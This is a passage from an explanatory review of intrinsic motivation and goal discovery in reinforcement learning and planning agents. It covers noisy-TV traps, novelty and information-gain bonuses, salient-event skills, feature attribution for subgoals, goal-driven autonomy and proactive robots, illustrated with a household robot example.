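Other sources of randomness can trap an agent as the television does. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in predicting features of the next observation. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus. The robot in the house would probably follow the cat,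 because the cat's movements are also hard to predict.

A permanent bonus also interferes with the robot's job. If the television gives a bonus of 0.05 on every step and the discount factor is 0.9, staying in front of it is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, more than the 0.31 for the delivery twelve steps away in the earlier example. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that an intrinsic reward that doesn't fade can pull the agent's policy away from the best one for its task.

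Bhaskara and Wang compared several signals in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern on its screen, and every cell in the other half showed fresh static on each visit. The agent started at the boundary, on the noisy side. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well its world model predicted the learnable half:

| Intrinsic reward | Mean prediction error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
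| Random network distillation, given the screen | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Improvement in prediction after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random wandering) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

The agent that sought prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Its error of 7.07 was the same as it would have got by guessing 0.5 for every pixel.

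The two results for random network distillation are the most informative, because they show that a novelty signal resists noise only if its input leaves the noise out. Burda and colleagues argued that their method avoids the trap because the image completely determines the target's output, which leaves no randomness to predict. That holds for the random steps in Montezuma's Revenge, where both rooms soon become familiar. But every frame of television static is an image that the agent has never seen, so the predictor has to start afresh with each one. If the network receives the agent's position instead, the spot in front of the television becomes familiar like any other.

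Visit counts should resist the static for the same reason, since a cell's count goes up whatever its screen shows. Their poor result is puzzling. A count bonus doesn't favor learnable cells over unlearnable ones, but neither does random wandering, which did much better. The grid had no walls, which made wandering unusually effective. Lobel and colleagues found counts more robust in a different test, where they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. As they replaced more actions, performance fell faster with random network distillation than with Coin Flip Networks.

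Disagreement resists noise because all the models learn to predict the same average. After enough static, each model predicts uniform grey, so they agree even though they are all wrong. But learning the average takes time, and training several models takes a lot of compute. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested disagreement on a simulated car in a valley, and gave the agent an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. The agent seeking disagreement covered 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without that action, and 61% with it.

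An older remedy did much worse, falling from 91% to 13%. It measures prediction error only in features that the agent's actions can affect, which should filter out a television that is always on. It probably failed here because the agent controlled the noise, like a robot holding the remote. Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress, fell only from 77% to 67%.

Information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's model, also fades when there is nothing left to learn. With the formula that Gruaz and colleagues use, the first pull of the lever raises the robot's estimated probability that the lamp will light from 0.01 to 0.505, while the hundredth raises it from 0.9901 to 0.9902. Information gain also fades when outcomes are random, because after thousands of them one more hardly changes the estimated probabilities.

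### Which signal finds the most?

Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated environments of 100 states, made up of corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had exits to many distant places, and in some the agent's actions had random results. They scored each agent on how quickly it discovered all the states, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits.

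Agents seeking surprise explored well at first, then settled in the random rooms because surprise there stays high. If an action leads to any of four neighbouring states with equal probability, its average surprise stays at ln 4 ≈ 1.39 however well the agent knows the room, while the surprise of a predictable action falls to 0. Agents seeking information gain eventually stopped preferring any action over another and moved at random. Agents seeking novelty kept visiting all the states about equally often.

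These differences would be hard to see in the signals. When the researchers computed all six signals for an agent that was wandering at random and still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. The two rise and fall together while everything is new, and diverge only once the agent knows the environment well enough that randomness is the main thing it can't predict.

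No signal was best in every case. Across 135 types of environment, information gain was generally best for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty was best for even coverage. In environments where many actions led back to the same trap, novelty was better than information gain for discovering states, because agents seeking information gain kept trying those actions. An equal mix of the two came close to the best score on all three measures.

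For a robot in a house that changes, covering it evenly may matter most. When the researchers added an unannounced external reward after 2,000 steps, novelty-seeking agents found it faster than any others with a single signal. But every agent in the study recognized each state perfectly and never forgot a visit. Such an agent would treat a room with a television as one familiar state, which a robot with a camera has to learn to do.

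### Why an intrinsic reward is not yet a goal

Suppose the robot has a good novelty signal and ignores the static. The first time the lamp comes on, the robot gets a bonus of 1, so it returns to the lever. The bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 visits to the lit hall and to 0.01 after 10,000, by which time the robot has moved on to the dumbwaiter.

The bonus is supposed to do this, but it doesn't preserve what the robot learned at the lever. Burda and colleagues saw the same effect in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with no external reward scored best when they interacted with objects such as keys, but their scores didn't stay high because they had no incentive to continue once this became repetitive.

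An agent that receives a bonus for novelty can look purposeful. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the external rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and so remained rare in the agents' experience. An agent could do this for hours without representing "get past the skull" as a goal or having any test of whether it had succeeded.

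If the robot's goal is "lamp lit", its test for success gives the same result the thousandth time it lights the lamp as the first, so it can return to the goal after losing interest in it. Keeping the skill can also lead to new discoveries. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of a child who has to learn to walk before they can reach new places that make them curious.

A bonus also applies to the whole observation. If the lamp came on while the cat was on the piano, the agent can't tell from the bonus alone which of the two was new. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), an agent playing Game Boy games gets a larger bonus for screens unlike any it has stored. An agent driven only by curiosity can't finish these games, so the researchers use curiosity to search for interesting snippets of play. A snippet records that something unusual happened, but not which part would be worth bringing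 about again.

Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, observe that agents driven by novelty perform impressively but don't learn options. When novelty spikes, their system creates a subgoal with its own test of success.

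## Turning one unusual event into a goal

If the robot lights the lamp once by accident, it could store "lamp lit" as a goal before it knows how to light it again. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (Barto, Singh and Chentanez, 2004) proposed agents that work this way. The idea came from children at play, who notice that something they did had an interesting result, practise until they can produce it efficiently, and then get bored and move on. They keep the skill and may use it later.

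### Skills for salient events

The designer first tells the agent which events are salient, or worth noticing whatever the task. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez used changes in light and sound as salient events. The first time a salient event happens, their agent creates an option that ends in any state where the event occurs. It then improves the option with every relevant step, even while doing something else. It also learns a model that predicts where the option will end.

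Each time the event happens, the agent gets an intrinsic reward of

r = τ[1 − P]

where P is the probability that the model gave to the event, and τ is a constant. If τ is 1, the first lighting of the lamp earns a reward of 1, because the model is still empty. Once the model gives the event a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.1.

This reward affects only what the agent chooses to do next. The agent learns the option from a separate signal, which depends on whether the event has happened. So the agent keeps the skill after the lamp stops producing this reward.

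Singh and colleagues tried this in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. Making this happen from the start takes 14 actions. The agent learned to work the light first and the monkey last, using the easier skills as steps in the harder ones. In a version where only the monkey's cry earned external reward, the agent learned much faster, on average over 100 runs, than one with no intrinsic reward.

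This seems to be due mostly to the skills rather than the intrinsic reward. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek compared three agents in the playroom. The first had only single movements, the second also created skills, called options, for salient events, and the third created options and received the intrinsic reward. The options helped a great deal. In a simplified playroom, the intrinsic reward added little, and the more weight it had, the worse the agent did. The agent kept valuing actions near the salient event long after the reward for them had gone. Barto and Şimşek point out that a single task is a poor test of play, which should help over many later tasks.

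The playroom agent discovered for itself only that it could turn the light on, and how. Its designers had already defined the salient events, which gave it a test for "light on". Its sensors reported which object was under its eye and its hand, and it had a ready-made action for each object, such as flicking the switch.

In *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, Soni and Singh had to supply even more when they moved the algorithm to a robot dog. The dog's task was to take a pink ball to a loudspeaker and then to the experimenter, who rewarded it with a pat on the back. They chose three salient events: getting the ball, reaching the sound, and reaching the sound with the ball. They also wrote behaviours, such as walking towards the ball, and a short list of state variables that included the ball's status, which could be "captured first time". Learning the three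 skills did not noticeably slow the dog down on its task. When it started with the skills already learned, it soon learned the task and then did it fairly consistently.

### Why copying the state fails

Suppose nobody has listed any salient events. The robot has a novelty signal, which jumps when the lamp comes on, and a camera image of that moment. To turn this event into a goal, the robot needs a test that later images can pass, but it has only one example to build the test from.

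The simplest test is whether a later image looks like the stored one. Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World*. When novelty rises far enough above its running average, their system saves the most novel image as a goal. It counts the goal as met whenever the whole current image is similar enough to the saved one, as measured by a standard matching routine. The system plans routes between its saved goals, and it solved several hard exploration problems faster than agents that sought only novelty or external reward. The researchers list as a limitation that each option tries to control every part of the state at once, which may be unnecessary or impossible.

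*Going Beyond State-Reaching*, by Bagaria and colleagues, starts from that limitation and compares the problem to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who has just balanced for the first time will try to repeat the same speed and posture, but won't wait for the same weather or wear the same T-shirt.

In the house, a robot that copies the whole state into each goal soon needs many goals. Suppose the cat has ten favourite spots, the study door can be open or shut, and the hall can hold zero to four parcels. The lit lamp can then appear in 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 different scenes, and the robot needs a separate goal for each. Each goal is also hard to practise, because the robot has to light the lamp while the cat happens to be in the right place. If the test checks only whether the lamp is lit, one goal covers all 100 scenes.

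Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, found a similar problem in planning tasks, where a state is a list of facts such as "block A is on block B". Their agents learned by hindsight, treating each failed attempt as a success at something they did achieve. The substitute goal was either the complete final state, only those facts from the original goal that had come true, or the same arrangement built from different blocks. With the two partial goals, agents learned policies that worked on large problems, and these goals were more effective than copying the whole state. These agents could use the original goal to tell which facts mattered, but the robot with the lamp has no original goal.

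Many designers avoid the difficulty by choosing the relevant variables themselves, such as the agent's position on a map, but then the agent can't discover goals about anything else.

### Finding out what was novel

The 2026 algorithm uses the novelty signal twice, once to detect an unusual moment and again to work out which parts of the image made it unusual. In the house it would go like this:

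1. Explore. The robot goes to a goal that it can already reach, and from there follows a policy that seeks both novelty and external reward.
2. Check for a spike. The robot measures novelty with a pseudocount bonus and keeps a running mean and standard deviation. If these are 0.3 and 0.2, a state has to score above 0.5 to count. The lit hall scores 0.8.
3. Choose ordinary states for comparison. The robot looks among the steps around the spike for the least novel states, which must score at least one standard deviation below the peak. Here it picks the hall a little earlier, when the lamp was off and the cat was on the stairs. This state scores 0.18.
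4. Extract candidate features. A computer-vision program marks out the separate things in the image, in this case the lamp and the cat.
5. Attribute the novelty. The robot edits the image of the lit hall, resetting one feature at a time to how it looked in the ordinary state. With the lamp reset, novelty falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With the cat reset, it falls only to 0.78. The robot keeps any feature whose resetting lowers novelty by more than 0.1, so it keeps the lamp and drops the cat.
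6. Build the test. The robot stores the part of the image that contains the lamp. The goal is met when that part of a later image is similar enough, whatever the rest of it looks like.
7. Train a policy. The robot creates an option that earns a reward of 1 and stops when the test passes. All its options share one goal-conditioned network, which receives the goal as an image with everything except the lamp blanked out. The robot also learns by hindsight, using five goals that it happened to meet during each episode.
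8. Choose where to explore next. The lit lamp joins the list of goals from which the robot can set out, and the cycle starts again.

For the last step, the robot considers only goals that it has a reasonable chance of reaching from where it is. It gives each goal o a score,

U(o) = αR(o) + V(o)

where R(o) is the average external reward it has earned while pursuing the goal, V(o) is the novelty and reward it expects from exploring afterwards, and α is a weight. It then chooses with probability proportional to the score. If the lit lamp scores 2 and the open study door scores 6, it sets out for the door three times out of four. Since the robot lights the lamp in order to explore from there, "lamp lit" is still a subgoal of exploration, like the upstairs landing.

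### When features share the credit

Resetting one feature at a time works if each feature contributes to the novelty independently. But a real lamp also lights up the wall behind it. Suppose the hall looks equally unusual whether the lamp is bright, the wall is bright or both are. If the robot resets only the lamp, novelty stays at 0.8 because the wall is still bright. If it resets only the wall, novelty stays at 0.8 because the lamp is still bright. The drop is 0 in both cases, so the robot keeps neither feature, although together they account for the whole spike.

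For such cases, Bagaria and colleagues use the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one by one, records how much the outcome changes when each is added, and averages over every possible order:

ψᵢ = (1/k!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Here k is the number of features, the sum runs over all orders of the features, B is the set of features that come before feature i, and v(B) is the novelty of the ordinary image after adding the features in B. Suppose the ordinary hall scores 0.2. Whichever of the lamp and the wall comes first adds 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each averages 0.3, so the robot can detect that both matter. The lamp and the cat contribute independently, so their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.02, the same as the drops from substitution.

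An exact calculation would require measuring the novelty of every possible combination of features, which means more than a million edited images for just 20 features. The algorithm therefore uses an approximation called DeepSHAP, which works backwards through the novelty network and assigns part of the spike to each pixel. The algorithm then averages these amounts over the pixels of each feature, and keeps a feature if its average is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all features.

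This cut-off depends on the averages of all the features. If five features have averages of 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, the cut-off is about 0.27 and the robot keeps the first two. If the averages are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the cut-off is about 0.22 and it keeps none. So the rule works better when a small part of a busy scene changes than when most of what the robot can see changes.

### How well it works

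Bagaria and colleagues tested the algorithm in MiniGrid KeyCorridor, VisualTaxi and Montezuma's Revenge, three environments where the agent sees only images and rewards are rare. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in a set of rooms and unlock a door. In VisualTaxi, it has to pick up a passenger on a 10-by-10 grid and drive to one of eight destinations. Neither gives any reward until the whole task is done.

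The two grid worlds have plain, unchanging backgrounds, so the researchers could use a simple program that traces outlines, and substitution with one ordinary state. For Montezuma's Revenge, they used the Segment Anything Model, a pretrained network that divides images into segments, and DeepSHAP with 15 ordinary states.

They compared the algorithm with three others:

- R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning method that explores by taking occasional random actions.
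- The Coin Flip Network bonus, which makes the agent seek novelty but gives it no options.
- Pixel Equality, which finds novel states and trains options in the same way as the new algorithm, but counts a goal as met only if the entire image matches.

Each method ran with five random seeds. By the end of training, the new algorithm had the highest average score in all three environments. Novelty-seeking did better than R2D2. Pixel Equality did better than novelty-seeking in KeyCorridor but worse in the other two environments, where it failed to learn reusable options.

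The algorithm only looks for new goals after reaching an old one, so if Pixel Equality gives an agent goals that are hard to reach, the agent also explores less and may find worse goals. To separate these effects, the researchers collected a fixed set of novel states from Montezuma's Revenge, had each method build its own tests from them, and turned off further discovery. Over four seeds, the agent with selective tests finished with about 1,100 points and the agent with Pixel Equality with 0. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of features matters, since both agents started from the same novel states.

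But Pixel Equality is an extreme form of copying. It requires the squared differences over all the pixels to total less than 0.01, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, one pixel that is off by 0.1 is enough to fail. The 2025 system by Bagaria and colleagues also compared whole images, but much more loosely. It beat novelty-seeking in VisualTaxi, where Pixel Equality did worse than novelty-seeking. That system could also plan, so the looser matching may not be why it won. The 2026 experiments don't include it, so they don't show how much selecting features improves on a looser match of the whole image.

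The scores in Montezuma's Revenge are also low compared with those of the agents that Burda and colleagues trained with random network distillation. The training conditions differed, but the lower scores mean that the results are better evidence about how to represent a subgoal than about how to play the game.

The tests the agent built were often sensible. One checked whether the player had entered a particular room, ignoring the score and the number of lives left. Another checked whether the player was near two skulls while holding the sword, which happens just before a reward. In KeyCorridor, one goal was to enter the locked room with the ball in it, regardless of where the key was or whether the door was open. In Montezuma's Revenge, the median test passed in about 71 different states, with a spread of 11. Some tests were much broader, such as one that checked whether the player was in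 a certain part of the screen in any room.

Bagaria and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on their settings:

- They tried cut-offs of one, two and three standard deviations, both for detecting a spike and for keeping a feature, with three seeds each. Most combinations scored over 1,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Lower cut-offs for keeping a feature worked consistently better, while no cut-off for spikes was best throughout training.
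- They replaced the Coin Flip Network with random network distillation. The agent selected similar features, but the credit was spread more thinly over the image, so the relevant features stood out less.
- They counted the options. The number rose quickly at first and began to level off at around 200. In Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm skips a novel state if an existing test passes within a few steps of it, which keeps the agent from creating many goals for nearly the same event.

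A low cut-off lets more features into the test, which one might expect to make the test stricter, so its better results are a little surprising. The researchers report that the resulting tests apply more broadly and make the options easier to learn.

### What can still go wrong

The algorithm relies on external vision tools. Both the outline tracer and the segmentation model look for objects, so the goals tend to be about objects too. The tools can easily mark out a lamp in an image, but not a change such as "the hall is warmer than usual" or "the dripping has stopped". They are also somewhat biased toward certain objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had to normalize the images to reduce the credit given to bright objects such as a white skull. A robot that already has a list of separate variables can use each one as a candidate feature without the vision tools, but somebody has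 to supply the list.

A more basic problem is that the method finds what was new, which isn't always what was interesting. One of the tests in Montezuma's Revenge passes only when the player picks up a key with exactly one life left. The number of lives is irrelevant to picking up keys, but it was presumably part of what made the moment unusual. If the cat had climbed onto the piano for the first time just as the lamp came on, resetting either of them would have lowered the novelty. The robot would have correctly credited both with the novelty and adopted the goal "lamp lit and cat on piano". It can't tell from one example that the two events were unrelated. To find out, it would have to see the lamp come on again without the cat, and even then the algorithm doesn't revise a test after building it.

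Ignoring the rest of the scene has a cost as well. A test that looks only at the lamp passes even if the robot knocks over a vase on the way to the lever. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train skills that each aim to change certain variables, and subtract a penalty for any change to the others:

reward = control of the target variables − penalty for side effects

This penalty was added to three existing methods for discovering skills. By chaining the new skills, agents could reach about three times as many distinct states as with the original methods. The skills also avoided unwanted side effects in later tasks whose goals didn't mention those effects. The approach assumes the agent already has a list of separate state variables. With such a penalty, the robot would again have to take the cat into account when lighting the lamp, but it would only have to leave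 the cat where it was, rather than wait for it to return to where it sat on the first day.

The robot may also build a goal on something it can't control, such as the cat. Some of the tests that Bagaria and colleagues' agent created depended on moving enemies, which are also hard to control. The researchers suggest filtering out such features by estimating how much the agent's actions affect them. Without a filter, a robot that learns by hindsight can record a success whenever the cat climbs onto the piano and credit whatever it was doing at the time. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a safeguard in which the agent learns by hindsight only from attempts that pass a test for interactions.

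## How planning agents respond to anomalies and opportunities

A planning agent has a prediction for every step, so it can detect anomalies like the blown bulb, where a familiar scene isn't what the agent expected.

Planning agents usually describe a state as a list of facts, such as "the robot is in the hall" and "the study is locked". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, the robot must be at the study door with the key to unlock the study, and doing so makes "the study is locked" false. A planner takes the current state, a goal and a model of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

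If a plan stops working, the agent can make a new plan or repair the old one. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023) points out that both remedies assume the agent's model of the world is still correct, apart from small errors. Both also keep the original goal, whereas research on goal reasoning studies agents that can also change the goal.

### From an anomaly to a new goal

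Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes a simple scheme of this kind called goal-driven autonomy. Suppose a navy ship is escorting two cargo ships, with the goal "cargo in harbour". Its planner produces a list of actions and, for each action, the state that should follow. At the third waypoint the plan predicts open water, but the sensors detect an unknown vessel. The agent then goes through four steps:

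| Step | What enters | What leaves | In the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | The latest observations and the predicted state | Any mismatch, called a discrepancy | "Unknown vessel to the north" |
| Explanation generation | The discrepancy and the states before and after it | A hypothesis about the cause | "A hostile ship is following the convoy" |
| Goal formulation | The discrepancy, the explanation and the current state | A new goal | "Vessel identified" |
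| Goal management | The new goal and the goals already pending | An updated list of pending goals, and the goal to pursue next | Identify the vessel, then resume the delivery |

The explanation matters because the same discrepancy can require different goals. If the vessel is a fishing boat, the convoy only needs to stay clear of its nets. The agent can use earlier observations to choose between the two hypotheses. If the vessel turned twice, each time just after the convoy did, only the hypothesis that it was following the convoy would explain both turns. An explanation can also correct the agent's beliefs about the world. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk developed DiscoverHistory, an algorithm that forms explanations that reveal hidden facts while the agent is acting, and uses those facts to improve the predictions in later plans.

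Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced this scheme together with an agent called ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. They tested it in a simulation that the US Navy uses for training. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, describe the three scenarios:

- Scouting: the ship's first goal is to identify nearby ships. A hidden submarine attacks, and ARTUE adds the goal of finding and destroying it.
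- Iceberg: the ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins. ARTUE adds the goals of taking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship.
- Submarine hunt: the ship has to find and destroy a submarine, and also sweep the mines that the submarine lays.

Molineaux and his co-authors compared ARTUE with other agents, including one that planned only once and one that replanned but kept its original goal. ARTUE outperformed both, and they concluded that every component of it was necessary. But the scouting scenario rewarded the ship for destroying the submarine, and an agent's original goal gave it little reason to do that, while ARTUE had a rule for this situation. ARTUE's designers wrote the rules that turn explanations into goals and gave each goal a fixed intensity that determines its priority.

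### What should the agent expect?

An agent could check its plan for discrepancies in several ways. In *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019) distinguish six kinds of expectation, five of which concern the outside world.

Suppose the household robot has a parcel for the study. Its plan is to open the kitchen drawer, take the key, go to the hall, pick up the parcel, go down the corridor to the study, unlock the door and put the parcel inside. It has just reached the hall. Meanwhile, the key has fallen out of its tray, a resident has closed the drawer, a chair is blocking the corridor and somebody has turned on the lamp. The robot could check:

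- Immediate expectations: the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one. The robot is in the hall and so is the parcel, so everything seems fine.
- State expectations: every fact in the predicted state.
- Informed expectations: the combined effects of all its actions so far. The drawer should be open, the key should be in the tray and the robot should be in the hall.
- Regression expectations: only the facts that the rest of the plan needs.
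- Goldilocks expectations: the facts that the rest of the plan needs, plus those that must hold now for all the plan's effects to be in place at the end.

To find the regression expectations, the robot works backwards from the goal. If regᵢ is the list of facts it needs after action i, the list before that action is

regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − addᵢ) ∪ preᵢ

where addᵢ contains the facts that the action makes true and preᵢ contains its preconditions. At the end of the plan, the list contains only "parcel in study". Before the last action, the robot must be at the study door with the parcel, and the door must be unlocked. One action earlier, "unlocked" drops off the list, because the robot is about to see to that itself, and "key in tray" goes on. By the time the robot has worked back to the hall, it needs four facts: the robot and the parcel are in the hall, the key is in the tray and the corridor is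 clear.

The kinds of expectation detect different changes:

| Change | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key has fallen out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The drawer is closed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chair blocks the corridor | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp is on | No | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent that checks only immediate expectations can finish its plan without achieving its goal. Muñoz-Avila and his co-authors give the example of an agent that has to turn on several beacons and doesn't detect that an opponent has turned one off again. The other four kinds of expectations prevent this. State expectations need the most sensing and regression expectations the least, but regression expectations require an explicit goal. Goldilocks expectations are for planners that receive only a task and a set of recipes for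 carrying it out.

Regression expectations seem ideal for an agent that only has to complete a mission, because they raise no false alarms. For goal discovery, they have the same drawback as compressing the state to suit the current task, since the robot would never notice that the lamp had come on. With state expectations, the robot would notice the lamp, but it would also notice every other change in the house and would need some way to decide which ones deserve a response.

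The sixth kind, metacognitive expectations, concerns the agent's own reasoning. For example, an agent may expect that whenever it finds a discrepancy, its next attempt to explain it will succeed. Suppose a mechanical fault makes a self-driving car stop much sooner than predicted, and the car can't find a cause. Its failure to find an explanation is itself an anomaly. This suggests that the car's model of its brakes is wrong, and the car can start diagnosing the fault. For now, human experts have to supply these expectations.

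### Harmless anomalies and real problems

Most anomalies don't matter to an agent's goals. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2019), in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, give the example of unexpected loud music in a shared flat. It is a problem for a roommate who is studying for an exam, but not for one who is doing laundry. Under their definition, a discrepancy is a problem if it meets four conditions:

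1. The agent observes it and did not expect it.
2. It restricts one of the agent's existing goals, which means that no plan can achieve the goal without removing the discrepancy.
3. The agent has an explanation that traces it to a root cause.
4. The agent was not trying to bring about that cause.

By this definition, the chair in the corridor is a problem if there is no other way to the study. The closed drawer and the lit lamp are not problems.

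The researchers tested the idea on a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. The vehicle's goals were to clear two areas where it expected mines and then return home. It also found mines elsewhere, some in the shipping lane and others outside it. To classify these mines, it used an explanation pattern, a template that links an observation to possible causes. In this pattern, an enemy submarine enters a cleared area and lays mines, which the vehicle later detects. The pattern applies only inside the shipping lane. If the vehicle finds a mine there, it adds the goal of having no mine at that spot. It could also trace the pattern back to the submarine and adopt the goal of having the submarine apprehended.

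Kondrakunta and her co-authors compared three agents: a baseline agent that ignored all anomalies, an eager agent that responded to all of them, and a third that responded only to problems. Six ships had to cross the harbour. The researchers varied the density of the mines and gave the vehicle a head start of 0 to 2 seconds of simulated time, averaging ten runs for each scenario. With no head start, few ships got through with any of the agents. With half a second, the eager agent had spent time on mines outside the lane, while the third agent had cleared one of its areas and some of the lane. At medium and high densities, the results of these two agents differed by two ships out of six. With 1.5 seconds or more, every agent had finished its planned work, so extra time made no difference.

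The second test was a simulated institution. The agent enacted policies at $25 each from a budget of $4,000, and each policy that the employees accepted raised the institution's reputation by 5 points. When employees objected, the agent could pay to settle the objection or ignore it. Ignoring an objection of intensity 30 lowered the reputation by 0.3 points, but ignoring one of intensity 80 lowered it by 8.8. The baseline agent had a negative reputation after 50 policies. The eager agent was slightly ahead of the selective one between 50 and 120 policies, but it ran out of money at about 140 and its reputation began to fall. The selective agent still had money and continued to gain reputation.

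These results show that knowing which anomalies matter helps when time or money is short. They are weaker evidence that an agent can work this out for itself. In the institution, the agent treated an objection as a problem if its intensity was at least 35, the same level at which the simulation's penalty rose from 0.34 points to 0.70. In the harbour, a mine in the lane doesn't seem to meet the formal definition, because the vehicle could clear both its areas and go home without touching that mine. The mine threatens the ships, and the vehicle responds to it because the designers built the purpose of the lane into the explanation pattern.

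### Acting before anything goes wrong

Goal-driven autonomy starts only when the world differs from what the agent predicted. Grosinger, Pecora and Saffiotti (2016), in *Making Robots Proactive through Equilibrium Maintenance*, describe a robot that can act even when everything is going as predicted. The robot needs a model of how the situation will develop if it does nothing, a division of all states into desirable and undesirable, and a list of available actions with their possible results.

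Let Fᵏ(s) be the set of states that could follow from state s in k steps if the robot did nothing. An action is beneficial in a state if the robot can take it there and every state it might lead to is desirable. Grosinger and her co-authors apply the word "opportunity" to the action rather than the situation, and they distinguish several types according to when the trouble comes and when the robot should act. They illustrate them with a person who should take pills at meal times:

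| Undesirable state | Time to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Now | The person is having lunch without having taken the pills, so the robot reminds them |
| Now | Later | The robot can't bring the pills during lunch, but could bring them in the evening |
| Later | Later | It is morning, and lunch may come without the pills, so the robot could give a reminder then |
| Later | Now | It is evening, and the person will be unwell by night, so the robot brings the pills |

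For the evening case, the formal condition is that at least one state in Fᵏ(s) is undesirable, but if the robot takes the action now, every state it could be in k steps later is desirable. The three types in which the trouble or the action lies in the future each have a weaker version, where the condition holds for some of the possible future states, and a stronger version, where it holds for all of them.

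The robot is in equilibrium when it has no opportunities within its planning horizon, K steps ahead. Each time the state changes, it looks for opportunities at every step from 0 to K ahead. If it finds any, its first priority is to fix present trouble immediately and its second is to act now to prevent future trouble, and it prefers both to waiting. It breaks any remaining tie by choosing the opportunity with the shorter horizon.

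The researchers ran this on a real robot with an arm, in a flat with pressure sensors under the chairs. The robot looked one step ahead, and each step was a part of the day. In the morning it found that a reminder to take pills might be useful at lunch, and waited. At noon the person sat down in the kitchen without having taken them. The robot drove over, gave a spoken reminder and went back to its place, but the person ignored the reminder.

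In the evening, nothing was wrong yet, but the model predicted that by night the person would be unwell and asleep, and the robot could neither remind them nor bring their pills while they slept. The robot brought the pills that evening instead of giving a reminder, because the person might respond to a reminder one step late. A robot that responded only to current problems would have missed this last chance to act.

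Grosinger and her co-authors also proved that the procedure always leads to a desirable state within K steps, provided the robot starts from a state where its actions can still produce one in fewer than K steps. The proof assumes the model is correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover a wrong prediction about bedtime.

Every type of opportunity in this model includes an undesirable state, either now or in the future, so the robot can prevent trouble but can't act just to improve an acceptable situation. If a dark hall and a lit hall are both desirable, lighting the lamp is never an opportunity. The researchers suggest that degrees of desirability might be useful. If the robot rated the dark hall at 0.6 and the lit hall at 0.8, it could have a reason to light the lamp even though the dark hall was acceptable. Someone would still have to supply the ratings, just as the researchers wrote the list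 of undesirable states and the model of the person's day by hand for the experiment.

### Suspended goals and extra goals

A chance event can also help an agent with a goal it has put off. To take advantage of this, the agent has to remember the goal and what kept the agent from pursuing it.

Aha describes a "goal lifecycle" that keeps such a record. The agent formulates a goal, selects it, works out one or more plans, commits to one, carries it out and evaluates the result. If something unexpected happens, it can continue, repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal, reformulate it or drop it. Suppose the robot can't find the key to the study. It defers the goal "parcel in study" and takes another parcel upstairs, where it finds the key on the landing. Because it deferred the goal instead of dropping it, the robot can recognize that the key makes the goal possible again and go back to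 it.

An event may also make an extra goal possible. Suppose an underwater vehicle surveying the seabed has 100 units of battery left. It needs 60 to finish the survey, 20 to get home and 10 in reserve, which leaves 10 to spare. It then detects an uncharted wreck. Inspecting the wreck would take 8 units now, but 30 if the vehicle had to come back from the far end of the survey area. It has enough battery for the inspection only if it goes straight away, so it can't add the wreck to the end of its list of goals.

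Wilson and Aha (2021) study decisions of this kind for an underwater vehicle that surveys several regions for mines. The vehicle has to choose the order in which to survey the regions, but if another vessel enters the area, it must first consider whether they might collide. Wilson and Aha argue that the earlier planning model was poorly suited to this work because many interacting quantities that change over time are hard to represent in it.

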